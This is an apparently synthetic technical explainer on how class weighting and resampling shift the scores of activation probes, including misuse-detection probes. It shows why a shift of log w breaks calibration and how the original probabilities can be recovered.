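# Ranking scores and calibrated probabilities: how to read the outputs of probes trained with class weighting

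## What does a probe output, and what would make it a forecast?

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to detect some property of the text the model is processing, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack or whether the answer the model has just written is wrong. The probe outputs a number between 0 and 1. An output of 0.8 can mean an 80% chance that the property is present, and most people will read it that way. But this reading is predictably wrong when the builder has given rare cases extra weight in training, which is common.

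The neutral name for a probe's output is a score. A score becomes a forecast when someone offers it as the probability of the event in the population where they use the probe. A score only has to put cases in a useful order, but a forecast can do that and still be wrong if its probabilities don't match how often the event occurs in that population.

Builders like probes because they use activations the language model computes anyway, so they add very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect cyber-offensive prompts, and Google has since put misuse probes of this kind into its user-facing Gemini models. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used probes at Anthropic as a first filter for prompts about biological weapons, followed by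 a classifier that needs more computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) covers monitoring for conversations in which a lot is at stake. Probes can also predict whether an answer is correct. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, used them this way on mathematics problems and sent the lowest-scoring 5% of answers to review.

### From activations to a score

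A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, often thousands long, called the token's activation or hidden state at that layer. Nobody assigned meanings to the individual numbers, but simple methods can recover a surprising amount of information from them.

The builder chooses a layer (Kramár and colleagues took one from the middle of the model) and then has to get from many tokens to one verdict. One option is to average over all the tokens. Another is to take only the last one, as in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), where the last token is generally a punctuation mark. Either way the result is a single vector h with coordinates h₁, h₂ and so on. A linear probe has one weight for each coordinate and one extra number b, the intercept,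 and it computes

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

This z is the logit. It can be any real number, and the sigmoid function squeezes it into the interval from 0 to 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid converts a logit of 0 to a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 to 0.88 and a logit of −3 to 0.05. Its inverse gives the logit z from the score s as z = log(s/(1−s)), the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 to the logit always multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Because the sigmoid always rises, sorting inputs by logit or by score gives the same order. Changing the intercept shifts every logit by the same amount, which changes every score but not the order.

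The sigmoid maps any number, even a temperature in degrees, to a value between 0 and 1, so this arithmetic alone does not make s a probability. Whether s can be read as one depends on how the builder chose the weights.

### Why training can produce a probability

The usual way to choose them is to minimise binary cross-entropy. Each training example has a label y, 1 if the property is present (a positive) and 0 if it is absent (a negative), and contributes the loss

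−[y log s + (1−y) log(1−s)].

A positive costs −log s and a negative costs −log(1−s), so a confident mistake is very expensive. Now take one kind of input and suppose that a fraction p of inputs of exactly this kind are positive. If the probe gives them all the score s, the expected loss is

E(s) = −p log s − (1−p) log(1−s),

and its slope is

dE/ds = (s − p) / (s(1−s)).

The denominator is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so the expected loss falls while s is below p, rises once s is above p, and has its only minimum at s = p. If p = 0.2, the expected loss is 0.500 for a score of 0.2, 0.693 for a hedged score of 0.5, and 0.640 for an overconfident score of 0.05.

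Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2004) define a scoring rule as strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting her true belief. The logarithmic score (cross-entropy with the sign reversed) and the Brier score, which uses squared differences, are both strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards to maximise, but most recent work reverses the sign so that lower is better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Many reasonable-looking losses are not strictly proper. For example, if the loss were the absolute difference between s and y, the best output for an input with p = 0.2 would be 0, not 0.2.

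So an unweighted probe's output can in principle be read as a probability, but this argument assumes that the probe can set the score for each kind of input separately, and a linear probe uses one set of weights for all inputs. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give a counterexample in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* The input is a single number x. Negatives are spread evenly between −3 and 1, positives evenly between −1 and 3, and there are equally many of each. The true probability of a positive is therefore 0 below −1, exactly 0.5 from −1 to 1, and 1 above that. A logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve, not these steps. Even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, the best curve has a slope of roughly 1.45, so inputs scored 0.79 are positive half the time and inputs scored 0.83 are always positive. Błasiok and colleagues use the example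 to challenge what they call a folklore belief, and they cite the user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, as a place where it appears.

When an activation has more coordinates than there are training examples, some set of weights will almost always separate the training classes perfectly. Cross-entropy then has no minimum, so the weights keep growing during training and the scores approach 0 and 1. Probe builders therefore add a penalty on large weights, as in the grammaticality probes. The penalty makes the logits less extreme, but by an amount that has no particular connection to the true probabilities.

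If the penalty leaves the intercept alone, the average score over the training set still equals the share of positives in that set. This is because the slope of the loss with respect to the logit is s − y, the score minus the label, and fitting the intercept makes these differences sum to zero. This guarantee is useful but modest, since it applies only to the average, and only on data the builder already has labels for.

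### Discrimination and calibration

A set of scores can be judged on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones. Calibration is how well the stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. If the scores are well calibrated, about 30% of the cases scored 0.3 should turn out positive. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, treat the two as separate domains of performance and point out that a model can have either without the other.

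A probe can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for ranking cases. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 cases are positive, and a probe gives every case a score of 0.2. The probe is perfectly calibrated, because 20% of the cases it scores 0.2 are positive. But all the cases are tied, so someone with time to examine only 2,000 of them would do no better using the scores than choosing at random.

Now suppose the eight negatives get scores of 0.90, 0.91 and up to 0.97, and the two positives get 0.98 and 0.99. The order is perfect, and a cut at 0.975 makes no mistakes, but the scores are wrong at every value if read as probabilities. The event happens in 0% of the cases scored 0.90 and 100% of those scored 0.99. The average score is 0.945, although the event happens in only 20% of the population, and a cut at 0.5 would flag everybody.

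One medical example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a risk of 10% as the threshold for advanced surgery. Van Calster and colleagues suggest imagining that all its outputs were divided by 100. The patients would stay in the same order, but no woman would reach the threshold. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a real case of the same kind, in which two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk were validated on two million British patients. The models ranked people about equally well. A random patient with the event scored above a random patient without it 77.1% of the time under the first model and 77.6% under the second. But the second model overestimated risk, and at the traditional threshold of 20% it selected 206 men in every thousand for treatment, against 110 for the first.

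A probe can also rank statements well without giving calibrated probabilities. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports probes that rank correct medical statements above incorrect ones, but whose raw outputs cannot be used as probabilities of correctness.

### Calibration refers to a population

Gneiting and Raftery call calibration "a joint property of the forecasts and the events that materialize". A probe can therefore be calibrated for one population and not for another. The population's prevalence, meaning its share of positive cases, matters most here.

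Suppose half the prompts in a test set are harmful, and 80 of every 100 prompts scored around 0.8 are harmful. In that test set, a score of 0.8 is a calibrated probability. Suppose the same probe is then used on traffic where one prompt in a thousand is harmful, but the harmful and harmless prompts are otherwise just like those in the test set. Harmless prompts are now 999 times as common relative to harmful ones, so for every 80 harmful prompts scored around 0.8, there are 19,980 harmless ones instead of 20. Only about 0.4% of prompts with that score are harmful, even though the probe distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts as well as it did before.

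Prevalence routinely differs between the training set, the test set and deployment. Cunningham and colleagues trained on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and assumed that harmful inputs make up a negligible fraction of real traffic. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam probes with as few as one to ten positives against 1,750 negatives, then tested them on a set with equal numbers of each. Prevalence can differ even across an ordinary train/test split. In Gulati and Wunder's data for one mathematics benchmark, the model Llama 3.1 8B got 10.7% of the training problems and 17.8% of the test problems wrong. On a harder benchmark the figures were 31.2% and 49.4%.

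A forecast has to be calibrated for the deployment population, which is usually the one of the three for which the builder has the fewest labels. Knowing the deployment prevalence helps a lot but may not be enough, because the cases themselves can also differ. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes a model of coronary artery disease that was developed on patients of whom 31% had the disease. Other researchers tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% of patients had the disease. The model's risk estimates were too high there, although the difference in prevalence alone would be expected to make them too low.

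### Why probe builders weight the classes

Most events worth monitoring for are rare, and a well-calibrated probe for a rare event will hardly ever give a high score. Suppose the event occurs once in a thousand inputs, and the strongest evidence the probe can extract from an activation multiplies the odds by 50. Then the highest score the probe should give is a little under 5%. It would flag nothing at a threshold of 50%, even if it ranked the inputs very well. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) shows the same effect in a statistical model of users' behaviour rather than a probe. At a threshold of 50%, the model predicted almost none of the transitions to help-seeking within a year. When the threshold was 6%, the overall rate of the event, the model found most of them, along with many false positives.

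Accuracy is misleading when one class is rare, because flagging nothing is nearly always right. In one of the cases in *PRISM* (2026), which covers tool-calling language models, always guessing the more common class is 99.92% accurate, while the linear probe, trained with class weights and used with a threshold of 0.5, is 93.83% accurate. That difference is not a good reason to prefer the constant guess, which never flags the rare class.

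Besides lowering the cut, a builder can change the training by multiplying the loss of every positive example by a class weight w, which is very common in probe work. Under balanced weighting, w = (1−π)/π, where π is the training prevalence, so the two classes carry equal total weight. With 10 positives and 1,750 negatives, w is 175. Builders use balanced weighting partly for convenience, since it takes a single setting in scikit-learn, whose classifiers cut at 0.5 by default. Tyagi and Heimersheim used that setting for their linear probes after finding that weighting the loss worked better than weighted sampling. Without weights, more than 99% of the loss terms in the example above come from negatives, so a builder may also fear that the optimiser will fit the negatives well and the positives poorly.

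Weighting pushes the scores upwards so that a cut at 0.5 flags some examples, but this moves them away from the frequencies that a probe trained with unweighted cross-entropy is meant to estimate. Gulati and Wunder balanced the classes in training, using weights for their logistic regression and oversampling the rarer class for their main probe, a small neural network. They are unusually explicit that the outputs are scores, and they decline to report any calibration measure because doing so would treat the numbers as probabilities, which nothing in their construction supports.

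## What does class weighting do to the score?

Giving positive examples a class weight of w multiplies the odds implied by the optimal score by w, which adds log w to the logit for every input. The weighted score therefore keeps the inputs in the same order but is wrong as a probability, and anyone who knows w can correct it by subtracting log w from the logit. This is exact only for a probe that minimizes its weighted loss for every kind of input, and fitted probes only come close to that.

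### The shift by log w

Take one kind of input again, and let a fraction p of such inputs be positive. If the builder multiplies the loss of each positive by w, a score of s has the expected loss

E(s) = −w p log s − (1−p) log(1−s).

The factor w in the first term is the only change from the unweighted loss. The slope is now

dE/ds = [(wp + 1 − p)s − wp] / (s(1−s)).

As in the unweighted case, the loss is lowest where the numerator is zero, which is at

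q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

Since 1 − q = (1−p) / (wp + 1 − p), dividing q by 1 − q gives

q/(1−q) = w · p/(1−p), and therefore logit q = logit p + log w.

For example, when p = 0.2 and w = 4, q is 0.5. The expected loss is 1.466 at a score of 0.2, the true probability, and 1.109 at a score of 0.5, so minimising the loss moves the score away from the true probability.

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, prove that the same formula holds for any differentiable, strictly proper loss with weighted classes, not just cross-entropy. For example, the weighted squared error wp(1−s)² + (1−p)s² also has its minimum at q.

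In a logistic regression, the intercept can account for the whole shift. If the true logit is a linear function of the activation and data is unlimited, training without weights and then adding log w to the intercept gives the same scores as training with weights.

Solving for p gives the way back:

p = q / (q + w(1−q)).

Suppose 2% of the training examples are positive. Balanced weighting then sets w = 0.98/0.02 = 49, and log w is 3.89.

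| True probability p | Odds | Odds times 49 | Weighted score q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 49 to 999 | 0.047 |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 49 to 49 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 49 to 9 | 0.845 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 49 to 1 | 0.98 |

A score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of 15.5%, and a score of 0.99 to 67%. The event is more likely than not only when the score is above 0.98. Dividing every score by the same number would not recover the true probabilities, because the weighted score is 47 times the true probability in the first row and about twice the true probability in the last.

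### A running example

In an invented population of 10,000 cases, 200 are positive, and the probe can only tell two groups apart. Group A has 1,000 cases, of which 110 are positive (p = 0.11). Group B has 9,000 cases, of which 90 are positive (p = 0.01). If the probe is trained without weights on enough data, it gives every case in group A a score of 0.11 and every case in group B a score of 0.01, so both scores are calibrated.

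Now the builder turns on balanced weighting, so w is again 49. In the loss, the 110 positives in group A count as 110 × 49 = 5,390, against 890 negatives. The best score for the group is the weighted share of positives, 5,390/6,280 = 0.858. In group B, the 90 positives count as 4,410 against 8,910 negatives, so the best score is 4,410/13,320 = 0.331.

Group A still ranks above group B, but adding up the scores as if they were probabilities gives an estimate of about 3,838 positives in a population that has 200.

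### The score as a likelihood ratio

The weighted score does measure something, and balanced weighting makes it especially simple to state. Bayes' rule splits the odds of the event into two factors:

p/(1−p) = π/(1−π) × f₁(h)/f₀(h).

Here π is the prevalence in the training set, and f₁(h) and f₀(h) are how common the activation h is among positives and negatives (or their densities, if activations are continuous). The ratio f₁/f₀ is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the activation favours the event. The first factor is the same for every case.

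Balanced weighting multiplies the odds by w = (1−π)/π, which cancels the first factor exactly. That leaves

logit q = log( f₁(h)/f₀(h) ).

The logit of the weighted score is the log of the likelihood ratio, which doesn't depend on the prevalence. In the running example, group A contains 55% of the positives (110 of 200) and 9.1% of the negatives (890 of 9,800). A group A activation is therefore 6.06 times as common among positives as among negatives, which gives a score of 6.06/7.06 = 0.858. For group B, the ratio is 45% to 90.9%, or 0.495, which gives a score of 0.331. A score of 0.5 means the activation isn't evidence either way, so the probability of the event equals the prevalence.

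If the builder collects another 9,800 negatives from the same source, the prevalence falls to about 1% and the true probability in group A falls from 11% to 5.8%. The balanced weight rises to 98, which keeps the score for group A at 0.858. This stability makes it easier to compare probes trained on sets with different shares of positives, but it also means that readers can't tell from the score alone how common the event is.

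Equivalently, the weighted score is a probability for a population in which half the cases are positive. With even prior odds, Bayes' rule makes the posterior odds equal to the likelihood ratio. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves a formula for converting a probability that is correct at one base rate into one that is correct at another. The formula assumes that the two populations differ only in base rate, so positives look the same in both, as do negatives. For a starting base rate of 50%, it reduces to the inverse formula above with w = (1−π)/π. Elkan considers it reasonable to train on equal shares of positives and negatives when the base rate is not yet known, and to convert later. The same conversion can handle a change in base rate during deployment.

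A weight below the balanced one removes only part of the effect of prevalence on the scores. With w = 10 instead of 49 in the running example, the scores would be calibrated for a population that is 17% positive (odds of 10 to 49). In general, weighted scores are calibrated for a prevalence of wπ/(wπ + 1 − π), and few builders will be working with a population that has that prevalence.

### What a cut at 0.5 means

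A weighted score is above 0.5 exactly when wp is greater than 1 − p, which is when

p > 1/(1+w).

With w = 49, a cutoff of 0.5 flags every case whose true probability is above 2%. Balanced weighting always puts this probability threshold at the training prevalence, so a score above 0.5 means that the case is more likely to be positive than the average training case. Flagging these cases may be sensible, but they include cases that are probably negative.

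The threshold can also be read as a judgment of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss has a loss of C, and correct decisions have no loss. Flagging a case has an expected loss of 1 − p and leaving it alone has an expected loss of Cp, so flagging has the lower expected loss when p > 1/(1+C). This is the same expression as before, with C in place of w. So if one miss is as bad as 49 false alarms, cutting at 0.5 after training with w = 49 minimizes expected loss.

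If a miss counts as much as 49 false alarms, flagging group A is equivalent to 890 false alarms and leaving it unflagged is equivalent to 110 × 49 = 5,390. For group B, the totals are 8,910 if flagged and 4,410 if not. The cut at 0.5 flags only group A, catching 110 of the 200 positives along with 890 negatives. If a miss counted as only five false alarms, it would be better to flag no cases at all, since leaving group A unflagged would be equivalent to 550 false alarms, fewer than the 890 from flagging it. The balanced probe with its default cut would still flag all 1,000 cases in group A.

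Elkan's general rule is to multiply the number of negatives in the training data by t/(1−t) to make a learner that cuts at 0.5 behave as if it cut at a probability of t. For t = 0.02 that factor is 1/49, which is the same as giving each positive a weight of 49. So a class weight is a good way to express costs if someone chose it for that purpose. Balanced weighting instead sets the weight from the class counts. In the example where the builder collects another 9,800 negatives, the implied cost of a miss doubles even though the consequences of a miss haven't changed.

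Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and then using the estimated probabilities to work out the best decisions. His main argument is specific to standard Bayesian and decision-tree learners, whose output he says changes little with the class balance. But one of his examples supports the advice for probes too. When a bank refuses a fraudulent credit card transaction, it gains the equivalent of $20, and when it refuses a legitimate one, it loses $20 by annoying the customer. Approving a transaction costs the full amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of the amount if it isn't. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 transaction when the probability of fraud is above 3.8%, but a $50 transaction only when it is above 23%. The bank can apply both thresholds if it has a probability, or a weighted score together with its w, but not if it relies on a single class weight with a fixed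 cut.

A weighted probe can be used with a different cost ratio C without retraining. Multiplying the threshold odds of 1 to C by w gives odds of w to C, so the right threshold on the weighted score is w/(w+C). For w = 49 and C = 5, this is 0.907, and group A, at 0.858, falls below it.

### The settings in scikit-learn and PyTorch

Most builders never write w down, because a software setting calculates or applies it. In scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, the option is class_weight="balanced", which gives each class the weight

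number of examples / (number of classes × number of examples in that class).

In the running example, positives get a weight of 10,000/(2 × 200) = 25 and negatives get 10,000/(2 × 9,800) = 0.51. The w in the formulas above is the ratio of the two, again 49. Using 25 as w in the inverse formula would wrongly give group A a probability of 19.5% instead of 11%. The comments in scikit-learn's *class_weight.py*, which computes the weights, contain a smaller example with four cases of one class and two of the other. The rarer class gets a weight of 1.5 and the more common class gets 0.75, so w is 2.

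The option keeps the total weight equal to the number of examples, 10,000 here. Setting the weights to 1 and 49 by hand gives the same ratio but a total of 19,600. Without a penalty on large coefficients, the two settings have the same minimum. But scikit-learn applies a penalty by default, and doubling the weight of the data has roughly the same effect as halving the penalty, so two probes with the same w can have somewhat different scores.

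The documentation describes the output of predict_proba as "Probability estimates", with no exception for weighted classes. This is accurate in that the numbers for the two classes add up to 1, and they may even be good probabilities for an imaginary population in which half the examples are positive. A user who doesn't know about the weighting can't detect it from the output.

The corresponding option in PyTorch's *BCEWithLogitsLoss* is pos_weight, which multiplies the positive term of the loss, so its value is w. For 100 positives and 300 negatives, the documentation recommends a value of 3, which makes the loss act as if the dataset contained 300 positives. It presents the option as a way to trade precision (the share of flagged cases that are positive) against recall (the share of positives that get flagged), with values above 1 raising recall. This describes the effect at a fixed threshold.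 The function's separate weight argument rescales an element's loss regardless of its label, so it doesn't produce the shift on its own.

Anyone who publishes a weighted probe should also publish w, or at least the class counts in the training set. Reporting only that the weighting was "balanced" is not enough, because that setting gives a w of 2 in one dataset and 175 in another.

### Resampling has the same target

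Some builders resample the training set instead of weighting the loss. Random oversampling repeats positive examples. If every positive appears 49 times, the total loss is the same as with a weight of 49, and so is its minimum. Random undersampling discards negatives. Keeping one negative in 49 leaves group A with 110 positives and about 18 negatives, and group B with 90 positives and about 182 negatives. The shares of positives are again 0.858 and 0.331, so the target is the same, but the probe is trained on 400 examples instead of 10,000.

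*Tipping the Balance* (2026), which re-examines resampling in clinical prediction tasks, explains that the model "learns probabilities from an altered event rate". The same correction applies to weighting and resampling. According to Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues derived how random resampling changes the probabilities a model is trained to estimate, and gave a formula for reversing the change, in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*. Caplin and colleagues match a weighted loss to the amount of resampling that would distort the scores equally, but they caution that both procedures also affect training, so in practice only one of them may produce a calibrated model after correction.

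### SMOTE and focal loss do not give a constant shift

The argument for oversampling depends on the copies being exact. SMOTE, short for Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, makes new examples instead. It picks a positive example xᵢ, picks one of its nearest positive neighbours xⱼ (usually from the nearest five), and places a new positive at a random point on the line between them:

x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), with λ drawn evenly from 0 to 1.

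The new points do not in general follow the distribution of the real positives, as Intharah and colleagues report from theoretical work by Elreedy, Atiya and Kamalov. The size of the discrepancy depends on the number of dimensions, the number of positives and the number of neighbours. Write f₁ for the density of the real positives, f* for the density of all the positives in the enlarged training set, and w for the factor by which their number has grown. The best score then satisfies

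logit q = logit p + log w + log( f*(h)/f₁(h) ).

The last term differs from one activation to another, so subtracting log w no longer recovers the probability. The term is also hard to estimate, because estimating it requires knowing the density of the positives.

Interpolation tends to pull points inwards. If xᵢ and xⱼ were independent draws, the points between them would have only two-thirds of the original variance. Neighbours are not independent, but the survey describes similar results by Blagus and Lusa for high-dimensional data, where SMOTE leaves the class means unchanged and reduces the variability. Scores would then tend to be too high near the middle of the positives and too low at the edges, even after the correction. This matters for probes because their inputs often have thousands of dimensions.

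Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017, is another popular remedy for rare classes. It departs from the constant shift for a different reason. It multiplies each example's cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the score approaches the label. A positive contributes −(1−s)^γ log s and a negative contributes −s^γ log(1−s), where the builder chooses γ. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy, and larger values make examples that the classifier already gets right count for less.

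Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0. With two classes, the score that minimizes expected focal loss is closer to 0.5 than the true probability, unless that probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. For γ = 2 and no class weights, these scores in the running example are 0.314 for group A and 0.154 for group B. Their logits are 1.31 and 2.89 higher than those of the true probabilities. If the true probability were above 0.5, the logit would move down instead.

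The true probability is still recoverable in theory. Charoenphakdee and colleagues give an exact inverse, which for two classes amounts to

p/(1−p) = s/(1−s) × φ(1−s)/φ(s), where φ(v) = (1−v)^γ − γ(1−v)^(γ−1) v log v.

The formula has no parameters to fit and needs no extra data, but it assumes that the classifier has reached the minimum of the focal loss. In their experiments on image classifiers, the correction improved calibration in most settings but worsened it for networks trained in the standard way on CIFAR10, a common set of small photographs. They suggest that large networks overfit and become overconfident, which can partly cancel the underconfidence from the loss. Removing only the underconfidence then makes calibration worse. The inverse for class weights depends on the same kind of assumption.

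### Recovering probabilities from a pneumonia detector

Caplin and colleagues test the inverse for class weights on a neural network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They observe that calibration and class weighting seem incompatible, and explain this by separating what an algorithm has learned from the score it outputs. In their model, the algorithm receives a signal about a case, forms a belief by Bayes' rule and outputs the score that minimises its expected loss under that belief. The belief can be correct on average even if the score isn't calibrated.

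This leads to a property called loss-calibration. A set of scores is loss-calibrated if changing all the cases with one score to another score can't lower the loss. For an unweighted, strictly proper loss, this is the same as ordinary calibration. For a weighted loss, it means that the event happens with frequency p among cases scored q, where p and q are related by the formula derived above. You can check this on labelled data, and if it holds, the inverse formula gives calibrated probabilities.

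Caplin and colleagues used a dataset of 112,120 X-rays, fewer than 2% of them labelled as showing pneumonia. They gave positives a weight of β and negatives a weight of 1 − β, so w = β/(1−β). They trained networks with β at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, which correspond to w = 1, 9 and 99. The last is close to the weight in the earlier study whose detector they were reproducing. With w = 99, a case with a 50% chance of pneumonia should get a score of 0.99.

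They then sorted the images into ten groups by score and compared the average score in each group with the actual rate of pneumonia. Only the unweighted scores matched the rates. As the weight increased, the scores moved further from the rates but stayed very close to the curves the formula predicts. After they applied the inverse formula, the scores at all three weights were close to the observed rates. This required no additional labels, unlike methods that fit a new map from scores to probabilities.

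This is good evidence that the shift can describe a real classifier at weights as large as those probe builders use, though Caplin and colleagues judged the fit by eye, from plots with logarithmic axes, on one dataset. Their setup was also favourable, because each image's score was an average over 80 networks, none of which had trained on that image. They think this averaging probably explains why the corrected scores were calibrated, since single deep networks are often overconfident. A single probe trained on a few dozen positives doesn't have the benefit of averaging.

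## Does the shift hold in trained models, and does weighting improve the ranking?

The log w shift holds closely for logistic regressions with a few inputs and plenty of data. It is less reliable for flexible models and for models with more inputs than training examples, such as many probes. Rebalancing the classes rarely improves the ranking. In most of the experiments below, it left the AUROC (the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one) unchanged or slightly lower.

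### Why a trained probe can miss the formula

A real probe doesn't fully meet the formula's assumptions because it is trained on finite data, usually with a penalty on large coefficients, and can use only linear functions of the activation.

A probe is misspecified if the true logit isn't a linear function of the activation. Suppose the activation has a single coordinate that takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and the event happens in 1%, 1% and 10% of those cases, respectively. The true logit is flat and then rises, so no straight line can fit it. The prevalence is 4%, so balanced weighting gives w = 24. With unlimited data and no penalty, the two probes come out as follows.

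| Coordinate | True probability | Unweighted probe | Weighted probe, after subtracting log 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.44% | 0.54% |
| 1 | 1% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 10% | 9.4% | 8.8% |

The correction doesn't recover the unweighted probe, because the class weights changed the slope of the line (from 1.58 to 1.44) as well as its height. In a probe with thousands of coordinates, the slopes can change by different amounts, and then the ranking changes. The new ranking could be better. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, describe misspecified simple models as the case where weighting has well-known benefits, since such a model can't avoid errors and the weights influence which ones it makes.

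Scikit-learn's balanced option keeps the total weight of the data fixed, but it still weakens a penalty on the coefficients relative to the data. The curvature of an example's loss is proportional to s(1−s), where s is the example's score. This is small for scores near 0.02 and largest at 0.5. Balanced weighting moves the scores towards the middle, where the curvature is higher, so the same penalty shrinks the coefficients less.

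In the running example, where 11% of group A and 1% of group B are positive, the true logits of the two groups differ by 2.50. Suppose the probe has one coordinate, equal to 1 in group A and 0 in group B, and the builder sets scikit-learn's C to 0.01 (a smaller C means a stronger penalty, and the default is 1). The unweighted probe estimates a difference of 0.73, and the balanced probe estimates 1.95. Subtracting log 49 from the balanced probe's logits gives probabilities of 7.4% for group A and 1.1% for group B, while the unweighted probe gives 3.7% and 1.8%. The balanced probe is closer to the truth, but mostly because the same C penalises it less. Setting C to 0.1 raises the unweighted probe's estimate to 2.06. A fair comparison of weighted and unweighted probes therefore requires tuning the penalty separately for each.

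### When the classes separate perfectly

Class weights may lose much of their effect on a probe that has enough coordinates to separate its training classes perfectly. Byrd and Lipton trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs, using 17 class weightings from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relationship. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of the models that differed only in their random starting point. The effect of weighting also faded in a language model trained to recognise paraphrases, and in a plain logistic regression on separable points in two dimensions.

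The arithmetic of cross-entropy explains why. When a positive example has a large logit z, its loss is roughly e^(−z). Multiplying this by w gives

w e^(−z) = e^(−(z − log w)),

so the weight has the same effect as demanding an extra log w from the logit. For w = 175 that is 5.2. But on separable data with no penalty, the logits grow for as long as training continues, and a fixed 5.2 matters less and less. The boundary approaches the separator with the widest margin, which depends only on where the examples lie.

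Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account of the fading effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) showed that the weights keep their influence if the loss falls like a power of z instead of exponentially. With such a loss, a class weight multiplies the logit an example needs, so its effect doesn't fade as the logits grow. But probes generally use cross-entropy, which falls exponentially.

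Most probes also have an L2 penalty (a penalty on the sum of the squared coefficients), which keeps the logits from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton found that the penalty restores some of the effect of the weights, but asked why anyone should have to tune a penalty to get the right weighting. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the size of the restored effect depends on settings unrelated to the weighting.

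In a small example, 10 positives lie at +1 and 1,750 negatives at −1 on a single coordinate, with weights of 175 and 1 respectively. The formula predicts a shift of 5.16, but weighting raises the logit halfway between the classes by 2.70 with C = 1 and by 4.97 with C = 0.01. So for a probe on separable data, log w can be the wrong number to subtract, and the right number depends on the penalty.

### Overfitting

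A probe that has fitted noise in its training set will give overconfident probabilities on new cases, with or without class weights. Its logits are too spread out, and subtracting log w doesn't reduce the spread because it shifts them all by the same amount.

Statisticians measure the two errors with two numbers, which they fit on new labelled data. The calibration intercept is the constant that, added to every logit, makes the scores sum to the number of events. If the only error is the shift from weighting, the intercept is −log w. The calibration slope is the factor by which the logits should be multiplied when a constant is also fitted. A slope below 1 means the logits are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5, two logits that differ by 4 should differ by only 2, so one case has about 7 times the odds of the other, not 55 times.

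### Resampling experiments in medicine

The best controlled test is by van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They simulated 24 scenarios that combined two training set sizes (2,500 and 5,000), four numbers of predictors (from 3 to 24) and event rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. In each of 2,000 runs per scenario, they trained logistic regressions, with and without a ridge (L2) penalty, on the original data and after random undersampling, random oversampling and SMOTE. They tested all the models on 100,000 new cases.

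Without resampling, the median calibration intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. With resampling, they were −4.5 or lower at an event rate of 1% (the formula predicts −4.60), −2.1 or lower at 10% (−2.20) and −0.7 or lower at 30% (−0.85). The agreement is good, but the published figures are upper limits across several methods, so they don't show how far below the prediction some medians fell. The simulation also suited the formula because the outcomes came from a logistic model, which made the regressions well specified.

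Resampling did not improve the ranking. The median AUROC was never higher after resampling than with the original data, and undersampling often reduced it, especially with rare events, small training sets and many predictors. SMOTE, and to a lesser extent random oversampling, also pushed the median calibration slopes below 1, a sign of overfitting. The unpenalised regression overfitted even on the original data, but less than after resampling.

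The same paper includes data on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant. Every model had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.80. The intercepts were about 0.05 without resampling and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. The training set had 518 malignant tumours among 2,695, so the formula predicts an intercept of −1.44 for the resampled models. At a cutoff of 0.5, the models trained on the original data detected only about 30% of the cancers. Lowering the cutoff to the training prevalence, 19.2%, gave much the same balance of errors as resampling. But reading the resampled models' scores as probabilities and treating patients above 30% would have produced less clinical benefit, by the paper's measure, than treating nobody.

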